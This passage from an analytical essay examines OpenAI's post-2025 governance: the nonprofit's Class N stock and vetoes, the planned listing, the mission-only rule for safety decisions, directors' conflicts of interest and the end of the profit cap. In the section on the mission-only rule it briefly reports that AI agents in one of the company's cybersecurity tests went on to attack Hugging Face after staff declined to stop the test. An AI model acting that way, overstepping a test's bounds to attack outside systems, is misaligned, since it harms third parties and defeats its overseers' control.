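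OpenAI then began another funding round. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reported the first $11 billion on 6 November 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays CNBC's reporting, put the total at $15 billion. Issuing that much stock would reduce the nonprofit's stake by only about a quarter of a percentage point, to 22%. To bring the stake down to 20%, OpenAI would have to issue about $125 billion in stock at the same valuation.

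The nonprofit could reach 20% faster by selling shares itself. Its $25 billion philanthropic commitment equals 2% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so paying for it entirely through share sales would reduce a 22% stake to 20%. A smaller stake would not affect the nonprofit's right to appoint directors. It would only make it easier for other stockholders to dismiss the directors it had appointed.

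### Control without a financial stake

Bracy and Aguilar see a problem for investors in the nonprofit's ability to sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the PBC's board. They argue that anyone who buys OpenAI stock is investing in a company whose controlling body must put its charitable mission above the share price and need not lose anything when the price falls. They made this argument in July 2026, when they explained why their coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, EyesOnOpenAI, had written to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They also say that no US charity has ever taken public a company it controls.

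Bracy and Aguilar also object that the PBC's certificate does not define the "safety and security" decisions over which the nonprofit has authority. Investors therefore cannot tell how often the nonprofit might override the company's commercial interests. They want the SEC to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI discloses these risks in full. They fear the SEC will do the opposite, because it has proposed rules that would require less disclosure from companies with high valuations.

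Their case for disclosure is strong, but the control without ownership they object to could help the mission. A nonprofit with no ordinary shares would have no financial reason to prefer a higher share price, so it would be freer to accept lower profits than one that relies on the company's stock to pay for its grants. But it would also lose the votes it could cast against removing directors, as the bottom row of the table indicates.

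Fuller disclosure could also strengthen the nonprofit's position. The warnings in the old investor agreements made it hard for people who signed them to complain when the mission came first. A prospectus that explained Class N stock as bluntly would make it harder for new stockholders to claim they had not been warned.

### Giving up Class N stock

The memorandum leaves the decision to relinquish Class N stock, "if ever", to the nonprofit's board. No investor or executive can take the stock away. But if the board gave it up, the nonprofit would lose its appointment right and all six vetoes, because the memorandum makes them conditional on holding the stock.

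The directors would have to justify under charity law any decision to give up the nonprofit's Class N stock. In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain argued that removing nonprofit control would violate the directors' special duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries and conflict with the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The same argument would apply to giving up the stock. No court ruled on this argument in 2025, because OpenAI withdrew its plan first. The nonprofit would probably also have to notify the California attorney general beforehand, since giving up the stock would be a change of control.

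The directors who would make the decision are not well separated from the business. Even after Paul Christiano's appointment, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the PBC's board and owe duties to the PBC. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". As PBC directors, the nine could hear from investors that Class N stock was depressing the share price, and then decide as nonprofit directors whether to keep it.

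The same overlap gives managers a reason to keep Class N stock. In February 2025, when Musk was trying to take over OpenAI, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain noted the newspaper's observation that companies commonly use such powers to "entrench the power of founders". A buyer who acquired most of OpenAI's ordinary stock still could not appoint its directors, which protects the mission from a hostile owner. It also protects Altman and his colleagues from stockholders, as long as the nonprofit's board supports them. Managers are therefore most likely to oppose Class N stock if the nonprofit uses it against them or if investors demand its removal.

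### The planned stock-market listing

A listing could create that demand. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially filed an S-1, the registration document a company submits to the SEC before selling shares to the public. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* quotes OpenAI's post: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." OpenAI added that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

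OpenAI has since become more definite about going public. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would do so in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told a Wall Street Journal conference that he believed the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

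No known public filing confirms that the nonprofit's rights will continue after the listing. A company that files confidentially must publish its registration document at least 15 days before marketing the shares to investors, so the details should eventually become public. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm sooner, in its first annual report on the mission, that both the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive. The group also stated that OpenAI had not amended the PBC's certificate since the restructuring.

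The existing terms favour the nonprofit. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's powers depend on its holding Class N stock, whether or not the PBC's other shares are publicly traded. But private companies often rewrite their certificates before going public, usually to simplify the classes of stock they created for earlier investors. If OpenAI did this in a way that disproportionately harmed the Class N holder, it would need the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit's board would face a choice similar to the one it faced in 2024.

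OpenAI still needs capital. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Investors told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that the company had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion in its autumn round and accepted $1.25 trillion. An analyst quoted by Fortune in June thought OpenAI had few sources of the money it needs besides the stock market. Investors who dislike Class N stock will have the most influence while OpenAI is preparing the listing, before they have agreed to buy.

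## Does the mission still come before investors' returns?

The 2019 structure put the mission before profit in every decision the business made, but the 2025 structure does so only on safety and security. On everything else, the PBC's directors balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not published how it determines which decisions count as safety and security.

### The mission-first clause

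When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, it said the business's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. A fiduciary obligation is a legal duty to put someone else's interests, or here a purpose, ahead of one's own. OpenAI added that all investors and employees signed agreements that this obligation always came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

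The clause survived the change from a partnership to an LLC. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain quoted it to the attorneys general from OpenAI Global's operating agreement, which says the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The 2023 Aestas agreement contains the same words. OpenAI GP, the manager of Aestas, signed that version for the members, many of them employees, under a power of attorney. Altman signed on behalf of OpenAI GP.

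The clause warned investors and also determined what the people running the business had to do when the mission and profit conflicted.

Under the clause, directors could approve a lucrative product to fund research, but they could not choose an option that was worse for the mission in order to increase investors' returns. This restricted the directors' reasons more than their decisions, because a board that thought the mission depended on OpenAI's growth could have justified most profitable plans.

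### Why an LLC could adopt such a rule

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, and the corporation has little freedom to change that. Delaware's statutes for limited partnerships and LLCs let the partners' or members' agreement expand, restrict or eliminate the fiduciary duties of whoever runs the business. The agreement cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which prevents one party from unfairly defeating what the others bargained for.

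Delaware allows this because it treats such businesses largely as contracts among their members. Someone joining a partnership can read the terms, negotiate them or refuse to invest. Someone buying shares on a stock exchange normally cannot negotiate, so the law protects them with fixed duties.

OpenAI used this freedom to redirect its manager's duties toward the mission, whereas many agreements use it to loosen them. The manager was an arm of a charity whose directors already owed a duty to the mission. Without the clause, the charity might also have owed investors the loyalty that a manager owes by default, and the two duties could have conflicted. As Not For Private Gain explained, the clause made the company's duties match the nonprofit's.

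### Balancing, with one exception

Section 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires the PBC's directors to balance profit, the mission and the interests of people the company affects. It assigns no weights to these interests, so directors can put either profit or the mission first. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that "Delaware law permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose."

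In May 2025, OpenAI accurately described a public benefit corporation as a structure that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". It now says this structure ensures that the mission and commercial success "advance together". That is closer to a hope than a rule, since directors need a rule mainly when the two conflict.

Not For Private Gain had asked for a certificate that put the mission first on all matters, for officers as well as directors. The attorneys general obtained this for one category, safety and security issues. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the certificate requires the PBC's board "to consider only the Mission" on these issues, and not stockholders' "pecuniary" (financial) interests "or any other interest". Section 141(a) of the same Delaware law allows a certificate to contain such a rule.

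On the matters it covers, the new rule is stricter than the 2019 clause, which let directors consider profit as long as the mission came first. Suppose two safety plans protected the public equally well, but one cost $500 million more. Under the 2019 clause, directors could have chosen the cheaper plan to benefit investors. Under the new rule they cannot choose it for that reason, though they could still choose it because the money would serve the mission better elsewhere.

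More questionably, directors who believe humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead could also count lost revenue, or a lost lead, as harm to the mission. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement published after it paused training in September 2026, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The directors are not allowed to treat that cost as a loss to stockholders, but they can probably consider whether a less careful company would gain from it.

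The two rules also apply to different parties. The 2019 clause imposed its duty on "the Company", while the new rule applies to the PBC's directors and the members of the nonprofit's safety committee. Employees make most safety decisions without consulting either group. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's cybersecurity tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

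Because of this and other incidents, Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. This incident is good evidence of poor judgement about safety but weaker evidence of a breach, because nothing public shows that a director weighed stockholders' returns, and it is unclear whether staff acting on their own have to ignore those returns.

### What "safety and security" covers

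The memorandum partly settles which decisions the mission-only rule covers. The rule applies to everything that members of the safety committee do in that role, and to the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. The committee oversees safety and security "with respect to model development and deployment", and is to have a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions in that area. Decisions about building and releasing models therefore seem to be covered by the rule.

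By September 2026, OpenAI had not explained how it interprets the phrase more generally. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI could clear this up by disclosing the relevant contract language. The later statement on human control does not define OpenAI's "consequential safety decisions", but it gives the September pause as an example, so the company evidently regards training and testing as safety matters even when no release is imminent.

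### A model with a known hazard

Suppose OpenAI is deciding whether to release a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and expects it to be very profitable. Under the 2019 structure's mission-first clause, directors could consider the expected revenue but could not accept a worse outcome for humanity to obtain it. The mission-only rule now applies, so investors' gains should play no part in the decision.

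In September 2026 OpenAI designated its model Astra as having critical cyber capabilities and still planned to release it soon. Directors can lawfully approve a dangerous release like this if they honestly believe that, with safeguards, it does more good than harm.

The text is less clear about which hazards count. Plaintiffs have accused OpenAI's products of psychological manipulation and of contributing to deaths, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. Most people would call these safety issues, and OpenAI would have only a weak argument for excluding them. It could say that the memorandum deals with risks "to teens and others" in a separate paragraph, so "safety and security" must mean something narrower, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. But that paragraph concerns risks from the "development and deployment" of AI, which is almost exactly how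 the memorandum describes the safety committee's area.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people's free use of ChatGPT. It also gives OpenAI a reason to favour advertisers over users, for instance by recommending a sponsor's product or keeping people in conversation longer.

The mission-first clause also covered the decision whether to run advertisements. Directors could have approved them if they thought the revenue would pay for research or free access, and that this was worth the damage to users' trust. They could not have let investors' wish for higher returns decide the matter. The Charter, which had the same priority as the mission, also promised to minimise conflicts of interest "that could compromise broad benefit".

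Under the balancing duty, it can. A board that considers advertisements slightly bad for the mission but very good for stockholders may approve them.

Parts of the decision might still fall under the mission-only rule. Showing gambling advertisements to someone who has told ChatGPT about a gambling addiction looks like a safety issue, and using private conversations to target advertisements may raise a security issue. The board could apply the balancing duty to whether to sell advertisements and the mission-only rule to how to protect users. But the two questions would be hard to separate if the features that harmed users also earned the most.

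### Lobbying against a safety law

Suppose a state proposes a bill requiring outside experts to test powerful models before release, and OpenAI expects expensive delays. Under the 2019 structure, OpenAI could oppose the bill only if it thought the bill was bad for the mission, perhaps because the tests were useless, and not just because the delays would cost investors money.

Under the more cautious reading of the new rules, that cost now counts. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain regretted that the mission-only rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying. The rule could also be read the opposite way, because it covers safety issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", and a law about testing OpenAI's models is arguably one of them. But the only part of that category the memorandum spells out concerns how OpenAI develops and deploys models. Executives may decide the company's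 position without asking the board, in which case neither reading would matter much.

Even the strictest duty to the mission would restrain OpenAI's lobbying only if the company accepted that its mission can conflict with its growth. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. In a submission to the US government in March 2025, OpenAI emphasised building AI to help people solve hard problems. If the mission is understood that way, almost any law that slowed the company down would harm the mission, and OpenAI could oppose it in good faith.

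Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, found another change in wording. In its tax filing for 2023, the nonprofit said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024 omitted "safely". Ebrahim argued in Fortune (2026) that the changes signalled a higher priority for profits than for the safety of OpenAI's products. They may reflect the company's attitude, but a description on a tax form does not change its directors' duties, which depend on the mission in the certificates of incorporation. Not For Private Gain found no public change to that mission since the restructuring.

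### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI said it feared a late race with no time for adequate safety precautions. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In 2019 OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received nothing.

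The promise was never precise, because OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not specify who would judge a rival's values. It also applies only if the rival is ahead. In an interview *Time* published in August 2026, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI shares that expectation, it is unlikely to conclude that a rival will get there first.

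Still, the 2019 structure gave the promise legal support. The operating agreement ranked the Charter's principles above profit, so investors had accepted in advance that OpenAI might step aside at their expense. The weakness was that the nonprofit could presumably have rewritten the Charter.

The Charter has a lower status now. The California memorandum requires the PBC to publish it and describes it as the principles the PBC "will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice's summary is slightly stronger because it presents using those principles as part of the PBC's commitment on its mission. A lawyer in that office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". But the promise to assist a rival is not in the PBC's certificate, and Not For Private Gain concluded that the certificate would have to include it for it to legally bind the PBC.

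If a qualifying rival appeared, the directors would first have to decide which duty applied. Under the balancing duty, they would weigh the benefit to humanity against enormous losses for stockholders, and could lawfully decide to keep competing. They would have to ignore those losses if the mission-only rule applied. There is a good argument that it would, because the Charter places the promise under "Long-term safety" and justifies it on safety grounds. OpenAI has not publicly taken a position.

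OpenAI also seems free to edit the Charter without telling California first. It must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the PBC's mission, but the memorandum doesn't require notice of changes to the Charter. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" on OpenAI's website, which could mean the version posted in October 2025 or any later version.

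In September 2026, the promise was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website, but it was missing from the newer principles OpenAI published that April. Altman listed these as democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The omission seems deliberate, but because the Charter still contains the promise, Euronews (2026) went too far in concluding that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". The closest passage in the new principles, quoted in The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, anticipates periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This falls short of the promise because companies can collaborate this way and still compete.

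In its later statement on human control, OpenAI addresses the danger that motivated the promise but proposes a different remedy. It calls for common safety standards, so that careful developers do not fall behind, and says that developers "must continue to compete". Shared standards may well be a more practical answer to a race than one company's withdrawal, but unlike withdrawal, they would not require OpenAI's investors to give up the business.

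### How much of the mission is about safety?

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring but considers the mission-only rule the most important concession the attorneys general won. The best case for this view is that safety failures can kill people and may be impossible to undo, whereas OpenAI can withdraw a bad advertising policy. If the greatest dangers of commercial capture involve safety, a strict rule on safety could be worth more than a general priority that directors could satisfy by arguing that the mission needs money.

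But safety is only one of the Charter's four headings, alongside broadly distributed benefits, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. Under the heading on benefits, OpenAI promised not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". A decision to help one large customer dominate an industry could break that promise without creating a recognised safety issue, and might be just as hard to reverse. The 2019 clause covered such decisions, but the mission-only rule probably does not.

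The loss of the old clause matters most if the PBC's directors are indifferent to the mission or under heavy pressure from investors, because the clause obliged even reluctant directors to put the mission first. Committed directors would be affected least, since the balancing duty leaves them free to favour the mission. It is uncertain how well the old clause worked, and the public record contains no clear case of OpenAI's directors giving up revenue because of it.

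Much now depends on who decides whether an issue concerns safety. If executives present a launch date as a question of commercial timing, the board may apply the balancing duty without noticing that it could have treated the date as a safety issue. The California memorandum does not give the nonprofit's board final authority to decide what counts as safety and security, although the unpublished contract on the committee's powers might.

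## Who may vote when the mission and money conflict?

Under the 2019 structure, directors with a financial stake in OpenAI's business could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The 2025 agreements contain no such rule. They require a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies, and a director who owns PBC stock can apparently vote on a payout to stockholders.

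### The 2019 rule

When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, it said that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, including any decision to pay investors or employees.

One rule limited how many directors could hold stakes, and another barred those directors from voting when the mission and money conflicted. Each rule depended on the other. If directors with stakes could have voted, three of them on a board of eight would have needed only two allies to approve a payout. Without the limit, eight of nine directors could have held stakes, leaving one person to decide every payout.

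The rule was needed even with charity law in place. Fortune explained that directors of a charity cannot take a share of its earnings. But OpenAI's business was a separate company, so a director could hold a stake in it without taking anything from the charity.

The ban on voting by directors with financial stakes extended well beyond payouts, because it applied wherever the two interests "may conflict". It could have covered decisions about delaying a profitable product or the terms of a contract with Microsoft. OpenAI's announcement did not specify who decided whether a conflict existed. If the whole board decided, directors with stakes could have argued that a question was purely commercial, but the other directors would still have outnumbered them.

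### What counted as a stake

The announcement did not define a financial stake either. In 2023 OpenAI stated on its website that its independent directors held no equity and that Altman held none directly. His only interest was through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. He had previously led Y Combinator, a start-up investor. OpenAI did not say whether this indirect interest barred him from voting.

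The first board under the rule had eight members, three of them employees (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and five of them outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley). Hoffman's charitable foundation was an investor. If all three employees had held stakes and the foundation's investment had counted as Hoffman's, half the board would have held stakes. The rule allowed only a minority, so OpenAI would have broken it on the day it was announced. Either the foundation's investment did not count, or at least one employee held no stake that counted. Excluding the foundation would have been reasonable because a charity's gains cannot legally enrich its founder, although he might still want its investments to do well.

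The rule referred only to stakes "in the partnership", so it did not cover directors' interests in other companies. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell electricity to OpenAI. If a contract raised Helion's value by 10%, he would gain about $170 million even if he owned no OpenAI shares. The 2019 rule would not have stopped him from voting on that contract. Directors' ordinary duty of loyalty might have, and still might today, but how it applies depends much more on the circumstances.

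### The 2025 requirements

The California Attorney General's memorandum deals with directors' conflicts through five requirements:

- A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent.
- The PBC must set up an audit and risk committee, a compensation committee, and a nominating and governance committee, each consisting only of independent directors.
- OpenAI must have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies.
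- Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their duties to each.
- Within a year of the restructuring, at least one current nonprofit director, besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The Delaware Department of Justice counts the committee's chair, so it states the last requirement as at least two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board.

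An independent director cannot be an employee or a member of management, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise the director's judgement, "in the determination of the PBC Board". This definition is wider than the one OpenAI used in 2023, when independence meant holding no equity in the company. A tie to a customer, supplier or competitor can now disqualify a director too. But the PBC's directors decide whether one another's ties could compromise their judgement, which is a matter of opinion in a way that owning equity is not. Not For Private Gain raised this concern in November 2025 and hoped the attorneys general would scrutinise the board's decisions.

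The effect of independence has also changed. It now determines who counts toward the required majority and who can sit on the three committees, but not who can vote on a particular decision. On a board of nine, up to four directors could fail the independence test and still vote alongside the others.

The conflict-of-interest policy may require some directors to step aside, and could even be as strict as the 2019 rule, but OpenAI has not disclosed its details. The nonprofit can veto changes to the governance guidelines but has no separate veto over changes to the conflict policy. Unless the policy is part of the guidelines, the PBC could apparently relax it on its own.

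### May directors own PBC stock?

The memorandum does not bar directors from owning PBC stock or receiving it as pay, and it does not limit how many may do so. Under Section 365(c) of Delaware's public benefit corporation law, owning the corporation's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against the public benefit. The conflict rules for ordinary corporations still apply, but they usually do not disqualify a director who receives the same dividend per share as other stockholders. OpenAI's 2019 rule, by contrast, treated any stake in the business as a reason not to vote.

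Companies often pay directors partly in shares so that they lose money when the company does badly, and directors with no stake may overlook waste. These are reasonable arguments for letting directors own stock, especially where directors are supposed to serve stockholders, but they are much weaker where directors may have to decide how much stockholders should give up.

OpenAI's breakdown of ownership at closing does not name individual employees or investors, so it does not show whether Altman or any other director owned PBC stock. The compensation committee, on which Altman cannot sit, would normally decide whether the PBC grants him the kind of stake he reportedly sought in 2024. This restriction is a partial equivalent of the old voting bar, but it covers only executives' pay. A public listing would require OpenAI to disclose how much stock its directors and top executives own.

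### One payout under both rules

Suppose a board has nine directors, four of whom hold stakes in the company, and is considering a $10 billion payout to investors. Some directors would rather spend the money on making AI safer.

Under the 2019 rule, the four directors could not vote, so the other five would decide. Three votes would be enough if the four left the meeting. If they stayed without voting, all five would have to agree, because Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present.

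Under the 2025 structure, the PBC's board decides. Unless the unpublished conflict policy excludes the four directors, all nine directors vote and five votes are enough. If the four vote for the payout, they need only one more vote to approve it.

| Directors without stakes who favour the payout | 2019 rule | 2025 structure, if all four stakeholders vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails, 0–5 | Fails, 4–5 |
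| One | Fails, 1–4 | Passes, 5–4 |
| Two | Fails, 2–3 | Passes, 6–3 |
| Three | Passes, 3–2 | Passes, 7–2 |
| Four | Passes, 4–1 | Passes, 8–1 |
| Five | Passes, 5–0 | Passes, 9–0 |

The rules produce different results when one or two of the five directors without stakes support the payout. Most of the five then oppose it, and it passes only if the directors who would profit from it may vote.

A payout conflicts less with the mission than it used to, because the nonprofit now owns the same kind of stock as everyone else. With a 22% stake, it would receive $2.2 billion of the $10 billion. The remaining $7.8 billion would still leave the business and go to other stockholders. The nonprofit could not veto the payment, because ordinary dividends are not among the six actions that need its approval.

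OpenAI is unlikely to pay a large dividend while it is losing billions of dollars a quarter. The same arithmetic would apply sooner to decisions that raise the share price but harm the mission, or to decisions about when to hold sales that let stockholders cash out.

### Directors' outside interests

OpenAI's website describes every nonprofit director it lists except Altman as independent. Not For Private Gain took a stricter view in September 2026, finding that six of the ten nonprofit directors it counted at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The table adds Paul Christiano, who joined shortly afterwards, and further holdings from *OpenAI Report Card*.

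| Director | Boards | Outside interests the critics list |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Both | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Both | More than $2 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, including Helion Energy |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer; equity in the chip maker Cerebras |
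| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Both | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Both | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Both | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Nonprofit only | None listed |
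| Paul Christiano | Nonprofit only | None listed |

All six directors with ties sit on the PBC's nine-member board. If every tie in the table ruled out independence, only three PBC directors would be independent, two short of a majority. If only employment ruled it out, eight would be independent. Not For Private Gain therefore rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this requirement, although the memorandum lets the PBC's board decide who is independent. To comply, that board must have found at least two of the five outside directors with ties to be independent.

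Vince is probably one of them. Asianet Newsable, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he will chair the audit committee, whose members must all be independent. OpenAI has not published its reasoning. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public confirmation that the three required committees existed or of who sat on them.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. Vélez and Vince run large banks for which OpenAI is one supplier among many. Higher OpenAI profits would do little for either bank, and higher prices would cost them money. Both men might still favour keeping a useful model available when it would be more cautious to withdraw it. Taylor's conflict is more direct because Sierra sells products built on OpenAI's models, so a long delay or a restriction on access could hurt his company.

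A director who owns part of a supplier has a clearer reason to want OpenAI to spend money. About two months after the California agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal equity. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this part of a pattern of "self-dealing". The holdings alone do not show that Altman or D'Angelo voted on the contract or that OpenAI overpaid. But a rule limited to stakes in OpenAI would miss some of its directors' largest conflicts. The 2025 definition of independence is better than the 2019 rule on this point, if the PBC's board applies it seriously.

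A stock-market listing would bring in an outside definition of an independent director, but it might not be strict. Nasdaq's rules, for example, generally disqualify a customer's chief executive because of the customer's payments only if those payments exceed 5% of the listed company's annual revenue, which would be about $2 billion at OpenAI's third-quarter rate. Nasdaq also exempts a company from having a majority of independent directors if one holder has more than half the votes for electing directors. OpenAI would probably qualify because the nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's board. The requirement in the California memorandum would then be the main protection.

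### The nonprofit-only directors

Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was at first the only director who sat solely on the nonprofit's board. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, sat on both boards at closing and has since left. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Vélez and Vince would join both boards, increasing the overlap between them.

Christiano became the second nonprofit-only director on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. Like Kolter, Christiano attends PBC meetings as a nonvoting observer, and has joined the safety committee that Kolter chairs.

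Whether this appointment met the California requirement depends on the word "current". The memorandum requires a current nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI's website had described someone who would "transition" to that role. This most naturally means that one of the directors serving in October 2025 would leave the PBC's board. None of those directors still on the nonprofit's board has left the PBC's. Under Delaware's summary, OpenAI needed only to have two nonprofit-only directors by the deadline, which it now has, and *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the California requirement too.

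The difference has little practical effect. Two of the nonprofit's eleven directors now serve only the nonprofit. If an existing director had left the PBC's board and no new director had been appointed, it would have been two of ten. Appointing someone who had never been a PBC director may even have served the purpose better.

Christiano also has fewer financial reasons than most to favour the company. Replying to readers of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that he holds no OpenAI equity. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and one reader asked about an agreement that reportedly barred departing employees from criticising the company and put their shares at risk if they disclosed it. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement but disagreed with the analysis the reader cited. Since he holds no equity, he has no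 shares to lose under the agreement. In the statement itself, he wrote that he does not believe the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

A majority of the nonprofit's eleven directors is six. However independent Kolter and Christiano are, they need four directors who also serve the PBC to vote with them.

### Can the same people serve both boards?

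OpenAI says its nonprofit and PBC share directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to help the mission and commercial success advance together. A separate nonprofit board of part-time directors would know less about the business it controlled and would depend on the PBC for most of its information. The two boards might also obstruct each other in an emergency. Shared directors see the PBC's plans early enough to oppose a harmful one.

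Not For Private Gain argues that the overlap between the two boards weakens the nonprofit's power to replace PBC directors. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors would be judging their own work, and the group doubts that even informed, conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles separate.

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a partial counterexample, but the directors who voted for it owed no duties to a public benefit corporation.

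The conflict is clearest when the nonprofit and the PBC's other stockholders are on opposite sides of a deal. OpenAI has reportedly proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, which could include the nonprofit's.

The choice would matter to the nonprofit. Suppose it owns 22% of a company worth $1.25 trillion. If the PBC issued new shares to give the government 5%, every holder's percentage would shrink by a twentieth, and the nonprofit's stake would fall to 20.9%, costing it about $14 billion. If the nonprofit supplied all the shares itself, its stake would fall to 17%, costing it $62.5 billion, and the other stockholders would lose nothing.

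As nonprofit directors, the nine should resist having the nonprofit pay for everyone else, but as PBC directors they would also have to consider stockholders who would benefit if it did. Delaware law does not relax either duty when one person owes both.

The required training is a weak answer to this problem. The memorandum assigns it to the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, so a PBC employee will give part of the instruction on resisting the PBC's interests. The training's stated aim is to ensure that directors' duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". That describes their role at the nonprofit, but as PBC directors they must consider stockholders' interests on most matters. Training can help directors notice which role they are in, but it doesn't make choosing between the two any easier.

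In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how directors had handled actual conflicts and whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyers. Separate lawyers would help because they would be responsible for advising only the nonprofit. The nonprofit could also adapt the 2019 rule so that, when its interests differ from the PBC's, only directors who are not also PBC directors may vote. At present, that would leave decisions worth tens of billions of dollars to Kolter and Christiano, so the nonprofit would first need to appoint more such directors.

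## What replaced the cap on investors' profits?

Ordinary stock replaced the cap, so investors and employees can now earn any amount from OpenAI. The nonprofit, which used to be entitled to all profits above their caps, now holds a little under a quarter of the public benefit corporation and a warrant that may bring it more shares. Compared with the old terms, this leaves the nonprofit much better off if OpenAI is moderately profitable and much worse off if OpenAI is extremely profitable. Figures from the trial of Musk's lawsuit suggest that, at the time of the recapitalization, OpenAI may already have been close to the point beyond which the old terms would have been better for the nonprofit.

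### How the cap worked

A profit cap was a multiple of what an investor had put in. It worked as follows:

1. OpenAI and the investor agreed on the multiple before the investment. For the first round it was 100.
2. When the business had profits to pay out, investors, employees and the nonprofit received payments toward their own maximums.
3. Anyone who had reached the maximum received nothing more.
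4. Once everyone had reached it, all further profits belonged to the nonprofit.

In March 2019 TechCrunch illustrated the first-round cap with a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. The cap would not affect the investor until returns reached that amount. TechCrunch reported complaints that the structure was "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved many of the same goals.

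OpenAI called the cap of 100 times the original investment "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and expected to set a lower one in later rounds. It also expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. Most of the money would then go to the nonprofit, even with the cap at 100.

### How the caps changed

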